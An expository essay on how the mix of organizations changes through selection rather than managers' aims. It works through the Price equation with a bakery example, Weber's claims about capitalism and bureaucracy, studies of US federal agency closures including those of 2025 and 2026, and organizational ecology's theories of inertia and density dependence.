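# Selection among organizations independent of their members' aims

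## What does it mean for organizations to be selected regardless of their members' aims?

The mix of organizations in a trade or a country changes as firms, public agencies, trade unions, churches and charities open, grow, shrink and close, many of them after a short time. One way to explain such a change is by what the people in charge were trying to do. Theories of *selection among organizations* explain it instead by which organizations survived, grew or were copied by new ones, and by what these had that the others lacked. The idea goes back at least to the sociologist Max Weber, and two schools have built research programmes on it since the 1970s. Organizational ecology studies the founding and closing of organizations much as a biologist studies births and deaths in an animal population, and evolutionary economics treats the habits of firms as things that spread or die out in competition.

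These theories are interesting and controversial because the outcome need not match anyone's intentions. A policy can spread through a whole trade, or vanish from it, without any manager trying to bring that about. Understanding how this is possible, and how much it leaves open, takes a few terms and a little arithmetic.

A *population* is a set of organizations that compete for the same customers, money, members or staff, such as the bakeries in one town or the charities that rely on the same donors. Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who founded organizational ecology, defined it in 1977 as all the organizations within some boundary that have a common form, according to the passage reproduced in Managing Research Library's *populations of organizations*. By their definition, a town's craft bakeries and its supermarket bread counters are two populations, but by the first definition they are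 one, because they sell to the same people. The choice of definition matters because whether a kind of organization is gaining or losing ground depends on which organizations it is compared with.

A *trait* is any lasting feature of an organization, such as a pay policy, a structure or a mission. The feature has to last for selection to matter. If bakeries changed their policies every week, it would make no difference which bakeries survived the year, because the survivors would no longer have the policies they had when the others failed.

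A trait can become more common in a population through *adaptation*, in which existing organizations change themselves. It can also spread through *selection*, even if no organization changes, when those with the trait survive, grow or multiply at a higher rate than those without it. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, distinguish selection, which changes the composition of the population while its members' properties stay constant, from learning or innovation, which changes the members while the composition stays constant. *Replacement*, in which new organizations take the place of old ones through entry and exit, often accompanies selection, but either can occur alone. Replacement occurs without selection if every bakery that closes gives way to another just like it, and selection occurs without replacement if one bakery doubles its sales while its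 neighbour's halve.

### Closing, growing and copying

Selection so defined can work in three quite different ways, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Some organizations close and others survive. George Price, whose equation appears below, called this subset selection because the survivors are a subset of the original population. Hodgson and Knudsen give the example of a wolverine that kills the slowest reindeer in a herd. The herd's average speed rises, though no reindeer runs faster than before. Bankruptcies act on firms in the same way. Each round leaves fewer firms and less variety among them, so the process ends with one survivor or none unless something else supplies new variety.

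Selection can also happen when organizations grow at different rates, even if none close. If firms with a trait grow faster than firms without it, they come to account for a larger share of the population's sales, jobs or members. Much of evolutionary economics deals with this kind of selection.

Finally, some organizations leave more copies than others. An apprentice leaves a bakery and opens a shop with the same recipes, hours and price list, or a chain opens its fortieth branch on the plan of the first. Hodgson and Knudsen call this generative selection. They count something as a copy only if the original helped produce it, it resembles the original in the relevant respects (including the ability to serve as a pattern for further copies), and the information behind the resemblance came from the original. Two bakeries that look alike because they are bound by the same hygiene law are not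 copies of each other. Copying in a looser sense is common. Hannan (1987), in a study of the founding of American labor unions, remarked that most foundings replicate an existing form. Whether organizations copy one another well enough for selection to have much effect on the copies is disputed.

The distinction matters because only copying lets selection build something complicated. Suppose an excellent bakery has to get twenty things right at once (the flour, the oven, the shift pattern and so on), and each of a hundred bakeries starts with an even chance on each of them. The chance that a given bakery has all twenty right is about one in a million, and the best of the hundred will typically have about fifteen. Closures can at most leave that bakery alone in the field, and unequal growth can give it the whole market, but it will still have fifteen things right. Suppose new bakeries then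 copy the survivors, making small mistakes. Most mistakes do harm, but occasionally one puts a sixteenth thing right, and new bakeries copy that one in the next round. After many rounds the population can hold bakeries that nobody could have expected to find in the original hundred, without anyone having to understand why the recipe works. Knudsen (2019), in *The role of selection processes*, simulated a population of organizations and found that the difference between selecting a subset and selecting through successors had important consequences for productivity and fitness over time.

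The claim about copying needs two qualifications. First, a bakery can also work out the sixteenth thing for itself. That is adaptation, and at least part of the credit goes to a baker who was trying. In practice, a firm that both grows and learns can get a long way without anyone copying it, so the claim is about what selection can do without adaptation. Second, new variety can arise without copying. *From episodes to populations* describes a system in which chance assembly keeps producing new patterns, and longer-lived patterns are more likely to become parts of the next ones. Selection there comes from differences in lifetime alone. An entrepreneur who builds a new bakery from practices seen in surviving ones is doing something similar, though this could fairly be called partial copying.

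Philosophers of biology have debated whether survival without reproduction counts as natural selection. The biologist Ford Doolittle argues that it does, because among things that never reproduce, those with features that help them persist will make up more and more of what remains. Peter Godfrey-Smith calls this "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept Doolittle's point where there is a population of such things, but add that such selection can explain why a feature persists, not how it originated. The same seems true of selection through firm closures.

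### The bakeries

Suppose two groups of bakeries in a town start with equal sales. Those in the first group give bread to people who cannot pay, which uses up the money they would otherwise have invested, and their sales stay flat. Those in the second group give nothing away, spend the money on second ovens and grow 20 per cent a year.

After one year the givers' share of the town's bread sales falls from 50 per cent to 1 / (1 + 1.2), or 45.5 per cent. After five years it is 29 per cent. After ten years the other bakeries have grown by a factor of 1.2^10, about 6.19, and hold 6.19 / 7.19 of the market, or 86 per cent. No bakery has closed, no manager has changed a policy, and no one wanted charitable bakeries to become a small minority. The managers of the growing bakeries may well admire the givers.

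### The Price equation

Price found a way to write down any change of this sort so that the part due to selection stands apart from the rest. In words: the change in a population's average trait equals a selection effect plus an effect of change within the members. In symbols, and in the form that Andersen, in *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis*, uses for firms:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\bar w},\, z_i\right) + \mathrm{E}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\bar w}\,\Delta z_i\right)$$

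- $i$ labels a member of the population, here a bakery.
- $z_i$ is the bakery's trait at the start of the year: 1 if it gives bread away, 0 if it does not.
- $\bar z$ is the average trait, with each bakery weighted by its share of sales. With a trait of 0 or 1, it is simply the givers' share of the market. $\Delta \bar z$ is its change over the year.
- $w_i$ is the bakery's growth factor, which is one plus its growth rate, and $\bar w$ is the weighted average of the growth factors. Their ratio is relative growth.
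- $\Delta z_i$ is the change in the bakery's own trait during the year.
- E is an average, and Cov a covariance, both weighted by sales at the start. To get the covariance, take each bakery's distance from the average in relative growth, multiply it by its distance from the average in the trait, and average the products. The result is negative if bakeries with the trait grow more slowly than the rest.

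In the first year the givers grow by a factor of 1.0 and the others by 1.2, for an average of 1.1. Relative growth is therefore 0.909 for the givers and 1.091 for the others. The givers are 0.091 below average in growth and 0.5 above average in the trait, and the product is −0.045. The others are 0.091 above average in growth and 0.5 below average in the trait, which also gives −0.045, so the covariance is −0.045. The second term is zero because no organization changed policy. The givers' share therefore falls by 0.045, from 0.50 to 0.455, which matches the direct count.

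The covariance also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of relative growth on the trait, here 0.25 times −0.182. Selection therefore depends on how much the trait varies. In the tenth year the givers' growth is still 20 percentage points behind, but they have become rare, so the variance has dropped to 0.136 and their share falls by only 0.023.

Now suppose that some managers change their minds. Each group has fifty bakeries of equal size, and at the end of the first year five of the non-givers start to give bread away. Each of the five has a $\Delta z_i$ of 1 and a relative growth of 1.091, and together they make up 5 per cent of the bakeries, so the second term is 0.05 × 1.091, or +0.055. The selection term is still −0.045. The givers' share therefore rises to 0.509, even though selection against them is as strong as before. If instead five of the givers had stopped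 giving, the second term would have been −0.045 and the share would have fallen to 0.409, half through selection and half through adaptation. In neither case could you tell from the totals alone how much of the change came from selection and how much from adaptation.

Frank (2025) explains in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that the first term changes the frequencies with the traits held fixed, and the second changes the traits at the new frequencies. The weight is 1.091 because the five converts had grown by the time they converted.

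The same formula covers bakeries that close, which have a growth factor of zero, and faithful copies, which count towards the growth of their originals. It does not cover a bakery that an outsider starts from scratch, because the derivation assigns every member of the later population to a parent in the earlier one. Such entrants must be accounted for separately, which makes the equation awkward to apply to a real industry.

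The second term also combines different kinds of change. Andersen calls it the innovation effect and includes imitation and learning in it. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022), which applies the equation to the rules of online communities, treats it as the effect of chance. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls it transmission, meaning everything that is not selection. The term would include a change of mind, a new law and a copying error.

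Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who criticize how the equation is used, compare it to a footballer who says his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner grants that the equation is an identity, true of any change, and predicts nothing. The defence is that it defines selection, and a newcomer to the subject needs a definition. That seems a fair reply, as long as nobody mistakes a covariance for a cause. If the givers happen to be in the part of town that people are leaving, their share will fall by the same 0.045 even though the free bread has nothing to do with it. Hodgson and Knudsen therefore use "selection" only when someone has traced the difference in survival to the members' interactions with their surroundings, and call the difference alone "sorting".

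### What "independent of aims" claims

The calculation includes policies and growth rates but not motives. The givers may give out of piety, for advertising or out of family tradition, and the result is the same as long as the growth rates are. Independence from aims means only that the people involved need not intend the outcome. It does not mean that they act foolishly or at random. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes theories of this kind as usually taking action to be "intendedly rational" and then examining how past choices and uncertainty lead an organization away from what anybody intended.

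Motives can still matter. The giving bakeries would not have existed without somebody's charity, and if enough customers had cared about the free bread to change where they shopped, the givers might have grown faster than the others, reversing the sign of the covariance. Hodgson and Knudsen argue that human choice always enters somehow when the criterion of survival is social. Managers' deliberate decisions lead to a bankruptcy, for example, even if no one decided the pattern of bankruptcies across the industry. Selection can also be deliberate. An owner of forty shops who closes the five least profitable every year is selecting much as a cattle breeder does, and Hodgson and Knudsen count such artificial selection as Darwinian. The outcome there clearly depends on the owner's aims, though perhaps not on the staff's.

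The result of selection need not be good. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that selection would still take place if the wolverine killed the swiftest reindeer or a dictator eliminated the most efficient firms. In the bakery example, selection favours growth in sales, which is not the same as good bread or fed neighbours. But the result is not necessarily bad either, even though the givers' share of the trade falls. They sell as much bread in the tenth year as they did at the start, and if they give away a fixed fraction of what they bake, the poor get as many loaves as ever. Their charity has become a small part of a much bigger trade. With the same gap in relative growth, the Price equation would give identical figures for a town where total demand for bread was fixed, but there the givers' sales, and the loaves they give away, would fall to little more than a quarter of the original amount.

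## Was Weber right that markets and bureaucracies outlast their members' motives?

The managers' motives did not affect the bakeries' market shares, because the calculation used only growth rates. Max Weber made a similar claim about whole economies some seventy years before Hannan and Freeman wrote. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, Weber (1905) asked where people got the idea that earning money, steadily and honestly, is a duty in itself, whatever they do with the proceeds. His model was Benjamin Franklin, who told young tradesmen that time is money and that a creditor who hears their hammers at five in the morning will wait another six months for repayment. Weber traced the idea to Calvinists and other strict Protestants, who had come to regard disciplined work in an occupation as a calling from God.

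By Weber's day the religious belief had mostly faded among business people, and he thought capitalism could continue without it, even if nobody consciously accepted the old maxims. A manufacturer who went against the market's norms for long enough would go out of business, just as a worker who could not adapt to them would lose his job.

Weber wrote that capitalism "educates and selects" the people it needs. This is a figure of speech, since nobody is doing the educating. The outcome results from many people's choices, such as customers buying cheaper cloth and lenders preferring punctual borrowers. The phrase also covers both adaptation and selection, and Weber did not estimate how much each contributed.

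Weber's main illustration is the textile trade of continental Europe before about 1850. A putter-out, a merchant who bought cloth from peasants weaving at home, might work five or six hours a day, pay the customary price and spend much of the rest of the day at the tavern. He kept proper accounts and ran a capitalist business, but he wanted only the living his family had always had. Then a young man from one of these families went into the country, picked his weavers, supervised them closely, sold directly to the final customers and cut prices to sell more. Competitors who would not do the same had to close or live on less. The newcomer often had no new machinery and only a few thousand marks borrowed from relatives. He won because he and others like him reinvested their profits, much as the second group of bakeries spent their money on ovens.

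Weber asked readers to imagine the old routine and based the rest of his story on several cases he knew. The story explains a mechanism but doesn't show how often it operated. He also described much business that this mechanism had not reached. Foreign trade had depended for whole epochs on monopolies and legal privileges, and shopkeeping was still changing as he wrote. For most of history, capitalist firms had usually been run in the traditional spirit. His claim that the market "inevitably" removes those who defy its norms seems right only where rivals are free to undercut them. Even there, as a later section describes, many badly run private firms last for decades.

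### What selection could not explain

Weber immediately pointed out a gap in this explanation. Competition could favour a way of life only if it already existed among whole groups of people, not just a few isolated individuals, and selection could not explain how it had arisen.

Weber argued that economic conditions did not simply produce the spirit of capitalism. Preachers and university graduates founded the New England colonies for religious reasons, with the help of craftsmen and small farmers, and people were complaining of calculating profit-seeking there as early as 1632. Large capitalists founded some of the colonies further south for business reasons, yet capitalism remained far less developed in them. Fourteenth-century Florence was the money market of the great powers, but its moralists at best tolerated moneymaking for its own sake. People considered such moneymaking a duty in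 the backwoods of eighteenth-century Pennsylvania, where a lack of coin sometimes threatened to turn trade back into barter. Historians have disputed the Protestant part of Weber's explanation ever since, but the logical point, which Hermida and Okasha also make, does not depend on that part.

Employers could not create this attitude with money either. Suppose a man mows 2½ acres a day at 1 mark an acre, and the farmer raises the rate to 1¼ marks. The man could now mow three acres and earn 3¾ marks. Weber reported that such men surprisingly often mowed only two, because that earned them their usual 2½ marks. Cutting wages to make people work harder had limits too, since badly paid workers did less and took less care. Weber concluded that people learned to treat work as an end in itself only through a long education, and that early capitalism had needed religion's help to get such workers.

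Motives mattered a great deal at the start. The claim that the market outlasts them applies to a later stage, when enough firms work in the new way that the rest must match them or close.

### The cage and the shell

The book's best-known statement of the idea is in its closing pages: "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so." The English minister Richard Baxter had written that care for worldly goods should lie on the believer's shoulders like a light cloak, which he could throw off at any moment. In the English translation by the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, Weber wrote that fate turned the cloak into "an iron cage". He added that capitalism now rested on machines and no longer needed the support of religion.

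The cage is Parsons's invention. Weber wrote *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, which Baehr (2001), in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, translates as "shell as hard as steel". Douglass (2016), in *"Shell as Hard as Steel" (Or, "Iron Cage")*, also credits the image to Parsons, and Brühlmeier (2024), in *Das „stahlharte Gehäuse“*, uses Weber's reading of Baxter to reconstruct how the original phrase came about. In 1975 Parsons did not remember having been aware of the iron cage in John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* when he made the translation, but in 1979 he was fairly sure that he had looked it up. Baehr thinks the allusion misleads in any case, because Bunyan's caged man despairs that God has abandoned him, whereas the people Weber imagined living in the shell are thoroughly pleased with themselves. A shell also suits the cloak better, since both are worn.

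The difference matters for the question of motives because a man in a cage still wants what he wanted before, though his wishes have no effect, while a shell is part of the animal. Baehr takes Weber to mean that capitalism has changed the people themselves. This reading fits the rest of the book. Weber found that continuous work had become a necessary part of the lives of the businessmen of his day, and that in the United States the pursuit of wealth often had the character of a sport. Other motives had replaced their great-grandfathers' piety and produced much the same conduct. This is a weaker claim than that motives do not matter at all, and the example of the mower who went home early suggests that the weaker claim is right.

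Weber left open whether the shell would last forever, writing that nobody knew whether new prophets might arise or old ideals revive. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell borrowed Parsons's phrase "iron cage" for a theory of why organizations become alike.

### Why bureaucracies should be hard to destroy

Weber made a separate claim about bureaucracies in *Economy and Society*, which was published after his death in 1920. He used the term for organizations of trained, salaried, full-time officials who work in a hierarchy, under fixed rules and from written files. These could include large firms, armies and churches as well as ministries. In a chapter reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, he argued that bureaucracy had spread because it was faster, more precise and often cheaper than administration by unpaid local notables. He also argued that, once fully established,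 it was among the social structures "hardest to destroy".

Weber's reasons for thinking bureaucracy lasts have little to do with competition. Officials depend on their posts for a living, so they share an interest in keeping the organization going, and no single official can stop it. The public depends on it too, because nobody outside has the training to replace the staff, and chaos follows if the work stops. Destroying the files would not end bureaucracy, as some followers of the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin had hoped it would, because officials and citizens would still have the habit of following the rules. He thought this habit allowed generals to re-form scattered armies and governments to restore order after a revolt.

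Weber added that a bureaucracy works for anyone who gains control of it. An enemy who occupies a country need only change the top officials. When Bismarck resigned after many years as German chancellor, he was surprised that the ministers he had made wholly dependent on him carried on as if nothing much had happened.

Weber was writing about the administrative apparatus as a whole, which a government can keep while opening and closing individual offices. The statistical evidence concerns individual offices, so it bears only partly on his claim.

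### Counting closed agencies

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those there in 1973. Of the roughly 175 agencies in 1923, only 27, or about 15 per cent, had ceased to exist by 1973. He concluded that agencies were very durable, though not immortal.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached a very different figure. Using the US Government Manual, an official directory with an appendix of abolished agencies, he followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 year by year. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed. Lewis gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article.

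The gap is larger than these percentages suggest, because many of Lewis's agencies were only a few years old when his data ended. Lewis counted 251 closures over 6,550 agency-years, or nearly 4 per cent a year. Kaufman's 27 closures come to about a third of one per cent a year. About six in seven of the 1923 agencies survived to 1973, but only about one in seven would have done so at Lewis's average rate.

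Lewis blamed Kaufman's sample for much of the difference. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears on neither of Kaufman's lists. More importantly, the 1923 list included only survivors, since it left out every agency that had closed before then. Kaufman also covered only executive departments, where agencies may be safer than independent ones. Lewis included both kinds, along with agencies designed to be temporary, although leaving out the temporary ones did not change his main results.

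The periods differ as well. Governments may have made sturdier agencies before 1946, and Lewis granted that those created before 1933 were more likely to rest on a statute, which protects them. But he warned against inferring too much from the old agencies that everyone can name. Few people remember defunct ones such as the Grain Futures Administration or the US Shipping Board.

Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if it changed its name, location and functions, even when some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. His rule for births worked the same way, so the National Archives and Records Service of 1949 counts as a new agency, although it kept much of the character of the National Archives Establishment before it. A reorganization can therefore add both a death and a birth to his data. When Congress abolished the Interstate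 Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created a Surface Transportation Board for the remaining functions. The Council on Economic Policy, founded in 1973, was absorbed into an Economic Policy Board a year later.

A stricter definition would lower Lewis's death rate, though his article does not allow anyone to calculate by how much. Weber's view is strongest here. If most functions survive the agency that performed them, the apparatus is as hard to destroy as he believed, and politicians often close only a particular arrangement of it.

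### Who closes agencies, and why

Lewis then asked what raised an agency's *hazard rate*, the chance that it closes in a given year if it has not already closed. Having a president from a different party than the one in office at its creation raised the hazard by about 67 per cent. The hazard was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and the House of Representatives, because divided government usually leaves an agency's defenders with some power. A change of House majority did not matter much alone. Agencies that one party had created while in full control, and that later faced full control by the other, fared worst and were about 20 per cent less likely to survive ten years.

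The hazard of closure was also about two and a half times higher in wartime, when presidents reshuffle the government, and agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. The Wilson Quarterly also lists small size as a danger, but most of Lewis's estimates for size are too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. He found no sign that agencies crowd one another out. Closures were less common when the government was creating more new agencies, perhaps because tax revenue was growing too.

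These results count against one part of Weber's account. If agencies served any master equally well, a new president would have little reason to close the ones that the other party had set up. Presidents do close them, which suggests that agencies keep something of their founders' purposes, or at least that the founders' opponents believe they do. Founders often intend their purposes to last, and Lewis was partly addressing a literature on how politicians "hardwire" their preferences into an agency's design. But Weber did say that a bureaucracy could be stopped only from the very top, and Lewis found the cause of the closures there.

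Politicians who close agencies are selecting deliberately, like the owner who shuts the least profitable of forty shops. Lewis's models contain no measure of performance, so we can't use them to tell whether politicians close the worst performers. His history of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, shows why this would be hard to determine. After a scandal over its loans in 1950 and 1951, both parties agreed that something was wrong with its lending, but most Democrats wanted to reorganize it under a single administrator, while Republicans wanted to abolish it.

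Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, came closer to the question by examining how an agency's risk of closure changes with age. The older view was that an agency is most at risk when it is new and grows safer as it gains supporters among its clients and in Congress. If founders are good at protecting their creations, the risk should instead be lowest at the start and rise as the founding coalition breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis proposed that politicians cannot see directly how good an agency is and learn mainly from scandals and disasters, which are rare. Because closing an agency is costly and almost impossible to undo, politicians do better to wait for evidence, close the agencies that have failed badly, and then leave the others alone. On this account, the risk should rise at first and later fall.

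In the same data on agencies created after 1946, the risk of being abolished peaked about five years after an agency began work. This also helps explain Kaufman's low figure, since many of the agencies on his 1923 list had probably already passed their years of highest risk.

The curve is weak evidence that performance matters. Carpenter and Lewis note that it could arise if an agency gradually loses its original protectors and then finds new ones. Elections could also produce it, because after about five years many agencies are serving under a president who did not create them.

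Carpenter and Lewis also found that closures were less likely when the deficit was high, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. Their explanation is that closing an agency is expensive and difficult, since the government has to pay for severance and relocation, win over the agency's supporters, and often set up another body to do the same work. In 1996 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that abolishing her department would save little if anything in the long run, since most of its programmes would continue. She had an interest in saying so, but she could cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that an earlier plan would have saved only 3.5 million dollars, from the loss of her own office and staff.

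Some closures follow a clear failure. Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989, after many of the savings institutions it regulated had collapsed, and divided its duties among other bodies, two of them new. The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, was more political. Republicans closed it in 1995, soon after winning control of Congress, and said they were doing so to save money, but many of them resented its move into subjects such as health care.

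### The closures of 2025 and 2026

Lewis's data stop in 1997. The largest closure since then is probably that of the US Agency for International Development, which the Kennedy administration set up in 1961. In March 2025, after a six-week review, the Trump administration announced that it was cancelling about five-sixths of the agency's programmes, and on 1 July it moved the remaining work to the State Department. Political turnover looks like the deciding cause. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, defended the closure by saying that the agency had little to show since the end of the Cold War, but a six-week review of thousands of contracts can hardly have measured their results. The circumstances also match Lewis's worst case, since Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress when the agency began, and Republicans held all three when it closed.

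Full Republican control was not enough to close the agency, which had survived it under George W. Bush and in Trump's first term. At 64, it was also far past the age at which agencies are most at risk. Lewis's model gives the odds of closure for a typical agency under a typical change of government, but the administration that took office in 2025 was unusually willing to close agencies.

The Corporation for Public Broadcasting was a private body that depended on federal money, so it would not have appeared in Lewis's data. Republicans had long accused public broadcasters of political bias, and in 2025 Congress took back the corporation's funding. Its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it. Here too the decision followed a change of government, and the argument was more about what the broadcasters said than how well they were run.

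The Department of Education shows how a statute can protect an agency. In March 2025, Trump ordered its secretary to prepare to close it, but only Congress can abolish a department it created by law. By the end of that year, the department had lost about half its staff but was still open.

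## Why did organizational ecologists expect replacement rather than adaptation?

Lewis's hazard rate is also the main tool of organizational ecology. In 1977 Hannan and Freeman asked why there are so many kinds of organizations. Most theorists at the time studied organizations one by one and assumed that managers reshape them to suit their surroundings. Carroll's *Organizational Ecology* (1984) treats the 1977 paper as a direct challenge to that view. According to George (2002), who wrote about the field for Stanford's business school, Hannan wondered why so many organizations fail if they can change so easily. Hannan, Carroll and others later searched for every attempt to set up a car maker in the United States since 1886. They counted 3,845, and only 11 per cent got as far as making cars.

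Hannan and Freeman thought organizations find it hard to change for several reasons. An organization cannot easily recover what it has spent on equipment and training. Its managers see only part of what is happening outside the organization. Any reorganization upsets the balance of power among departments, so somebody resists it. The law may keep the organization out of a new line of business, and customers or funders may stop trusting it if it abandons what it was known for.

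If these pressures are strong, an industry changes mostly because old organizations close and different ones open. George gives the example of American airlines, where Pan Am, TWA and Eastern have all disappeared although the industry has adapted well enough. In terms of the Price equation, Hannan and Freeman expected the selection term to be larger than the term for change within individual organizations. New kinds of organization would come from entrants, which the equation leaves out.

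### Why selection should favour rigid organizations

Hannan and Freeman argued in 1984 that selection itself produces rigid organizations. This was their answer to the objection that, if rigidity is such a handicap, flexible organizations should have driven out the rigid ones long ago. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) sets out the argument before testing it.

The argument starts from two things a formal organization can do that a loose group of people cannot. It can be reliable, delivering the same quality on time, and accountable, showing afterwards how it spent the money and why it made each decision. Clients, investors and members may care about these qualities more than about low cost. Eastern Airlines guaranteed every passenger a seat on its shuttle, and in June 1961 it put on an extra aircraft for one passenger when the scheduled flight was full. The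 publicity more than paid for the trip. Accountability matters most where the risks are high, as in a hospital, which cannot promise that a patient will recover but can show that a licensed doctor followed accepted procedure.

To be reliable and accountable, an organization has to keep doing much the same things even as staff leave. Hannan and Freeman called a structure that allows this *reproducible*. Formal goals and standard routines make a structure reproducible but also hard to change, because people build careers around them and defend them. Clients and funders who choose reliable organizations therefore end up favouring rigid ones, though none of them wanted rigidity.

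Finally, organizations that do change become less reliable and more likely to close while they reorganize, because their old routines have stopped and the new ones do not yet work. This period lasts longer when the change has to pass through more departments.

Hannan and Freeman limited the claim to the *core* of an organization, meaning its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and broad marketing strategy (which clients it serves and how it draws resources from them). Other features, such as joint ventures or links between boards of directors, are peripheral, and an organization can change them fairly safely. They also defined *structural inertia* relative to how fast the surroundings change. A firm that needs four years to reorganize is inert in a trade whose technology changes every two years, but not in one where it changes every thirty. They expected inertia to grow with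 an organization's age and size.

In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004) derived that the median level of inertia in a closed population rises over time. Suppose half of a group of firms reorganize so often that 10 per cent close each year, while the other half stay as they are and lose 5 per cent. After twenty years, about three-quarters of the survivors will be firms of the stable kind, even if no firm has become more rigid.

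This argument depends on core change being more dangerous than standing still. Standing still is also risky, because a firm can reliably make something people no longer buy. George reports that the ecologists accept that changing the core may be necessary when conditions shift dramatically. But they claim that the disruption usually comes first and often kills the organization before the benefit arrives.

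### Acceptance and crowding

Hannan and Freeman asked about kinds of organizations, so their theory also had to explain how a kind becomes common. In 1986 Hannan proposed that this depends on how many organizations of that kind already exist. Ecologists call this number the population's *density* and his theory *density dependence*.

Take cooperative bakeries. The first few in a region have to explain to every bank, landlord and recruit what a cooperative bakery is. Each new one makes the idea more familiar, so more people found them and fewer fail. Ecologists call this *legitimation*. After a certain point everybody knows what they are, and another cooperative bakery mainly takes customers and staff from the rest. Foundings should therefore first rise and then fall as numbers grow, and the death rate should first fall and then rise. A common way to write the two curves is:

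$$\lambda(N) = \lambda_0\, e^{\,aN - bN^2} \qquad\qquad \mu(N) = \mu_0\, e^{-cN + dN^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of bakeries, $\lambda$ is the number founded each year, and $\mu$ is the chance that any one bakery closes during the year. The terms in $N$ represent legitimation, and the terms in $N^2$ represent competition. The $N^2$ terms are small at first but outweigh the $N$ terms once $N$ is large enough. For illustration, let $\lambda_0$ be 4 and $\mu_0$ be 10 per cent, with $a$ = 0.02, $b$ = 0.0001, $c$ = 0.01 and $d$ = 0.00005.

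| Bakeries | Foundings a year | Chance of closing | Closures a year | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 9.1% | 0.9 | +3.9 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 6.9% | 3.4 | +5.0 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 6.1% | 6.1 | +4.8 |
| 140 | 9.3 | 6.6% | 9.2 | +0.1 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 10.0% | 20.0 | −16.0 |

The population grows to about 140 bakeries, a number no founder aimed for, and stays there even though about nine close and as many open each year.

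Geroski (2000), in *Exploring the Niche Overlaps Between Organizational Ecology and Industrial Economics*, gives a simpler formula in which the population changes by $(\alpha - \beta N)N$ a year and settles at $\alpha/\beta$, the *carrying capacity*. The growth rate per organization in this formula is highest when there are fewest organizations, so early growth speeds up only through compounding, not through legitimation as Geroski suggests. The formula is more useful for showing when two kinds of organization can coexist. If a second population of size $M$ draws on some of the same resources, the first changes by $(\alpha - \beta N - \psi M)N$. When the second kind is already at its own capacity, also $\alpha/\beta$, a handful of newcomers of the first kind grow at the rate $\alpha(1 - \psi/\beta)$. This is positive only if $\psi$ is smaller than $\beta$, meaning that the established kind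 crowds the newcomers less than it crowds itself, as it will if the newcomers rely partly on different customers, staff or donors. There can then be as many kinds of organization as there are sufficiently different sets of resources to live on, which is one answer to the question of 1977.

Hannan and Freeman tested the density curves on American labour unions from 1836 to 1985, and Carroll and Anand Swaminathan tested them on American breweries from 1633 to 1988. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, single out these two studies as strong support for the predicted death rates and also judge the evidence on foundings strong.

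Other populations did not fit the predicted pattern. Among early American telephone companies, death rates rose with the number of rivals from the start. Studies of California wineries and of voluntary social service organizations in Toronto between 1970 and 1982 did not find the predicted death rates either. Carroll and Hannan replied that these studies tended to lack data on a population's first years, when legitimation has its effect. The winery data, for example, omit 1934 to 1939, just after Prohibition. Singh and Lumsden accept only part of this reply, since some of the telephone data do cover the early years. Missing years also cannot explain why crowding, which comes late, sometimes failed to raise the death rate, or why the same incomplete records gave the predicted curve for foundings.

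The curves in the table level off, whereas many real populations peak and then shrink. Carroll and Hannan suggested in 1990 that organizations founded in crowded years stay weak for life. They start short of resources, never develop proper routines, and often end up in marginal parts of the market because the good positions are taken. A population that fills up quickly would then contain many weak members whose closures later shrink it.

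### Age, size and the width of the market

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that new organizations are more likely to fail than old ones, a pattern that became known as the *liability of newness*. Staff at a new organization are still learning their jobs and how to trust one another, and its rivals already have the customers. Hannan and Freeman reached the same conclusion from their own argument, because reliability should improve with practice.

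Falling death rates do not prove that organizations get safer with age, however. Suppose that half of a group of new shops are badly run and have a 30 per cent chance of closing each year, while the other half have a 5 per cent chance. In the first year, 17.5 per cent of the shops close. By the tenth year almost all the badly run shops have gone, and the rate is about 6.5 per cent, though no shop has improved. Hannan found in 1988 that the risk still fell with age after allowing statistically for hidden differences of this kind. Size is a more serious rival explanation, because most new organizations are small, and small ones have trouble raising capital and keeping staff. George reports that once researchers take size into account, the disadvantage of youth often disappears, and old firms may even be at greater risk because their way of working is out of date. Among Kelly and Amburgey's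 airlines, large carriers failed less often and age made no detectable difference. Other studies find that risk peaks a few years after founding, when the initial money and goodwill run out. Carpenter and Lewis found a similar peak, at five years, among federal agencies.

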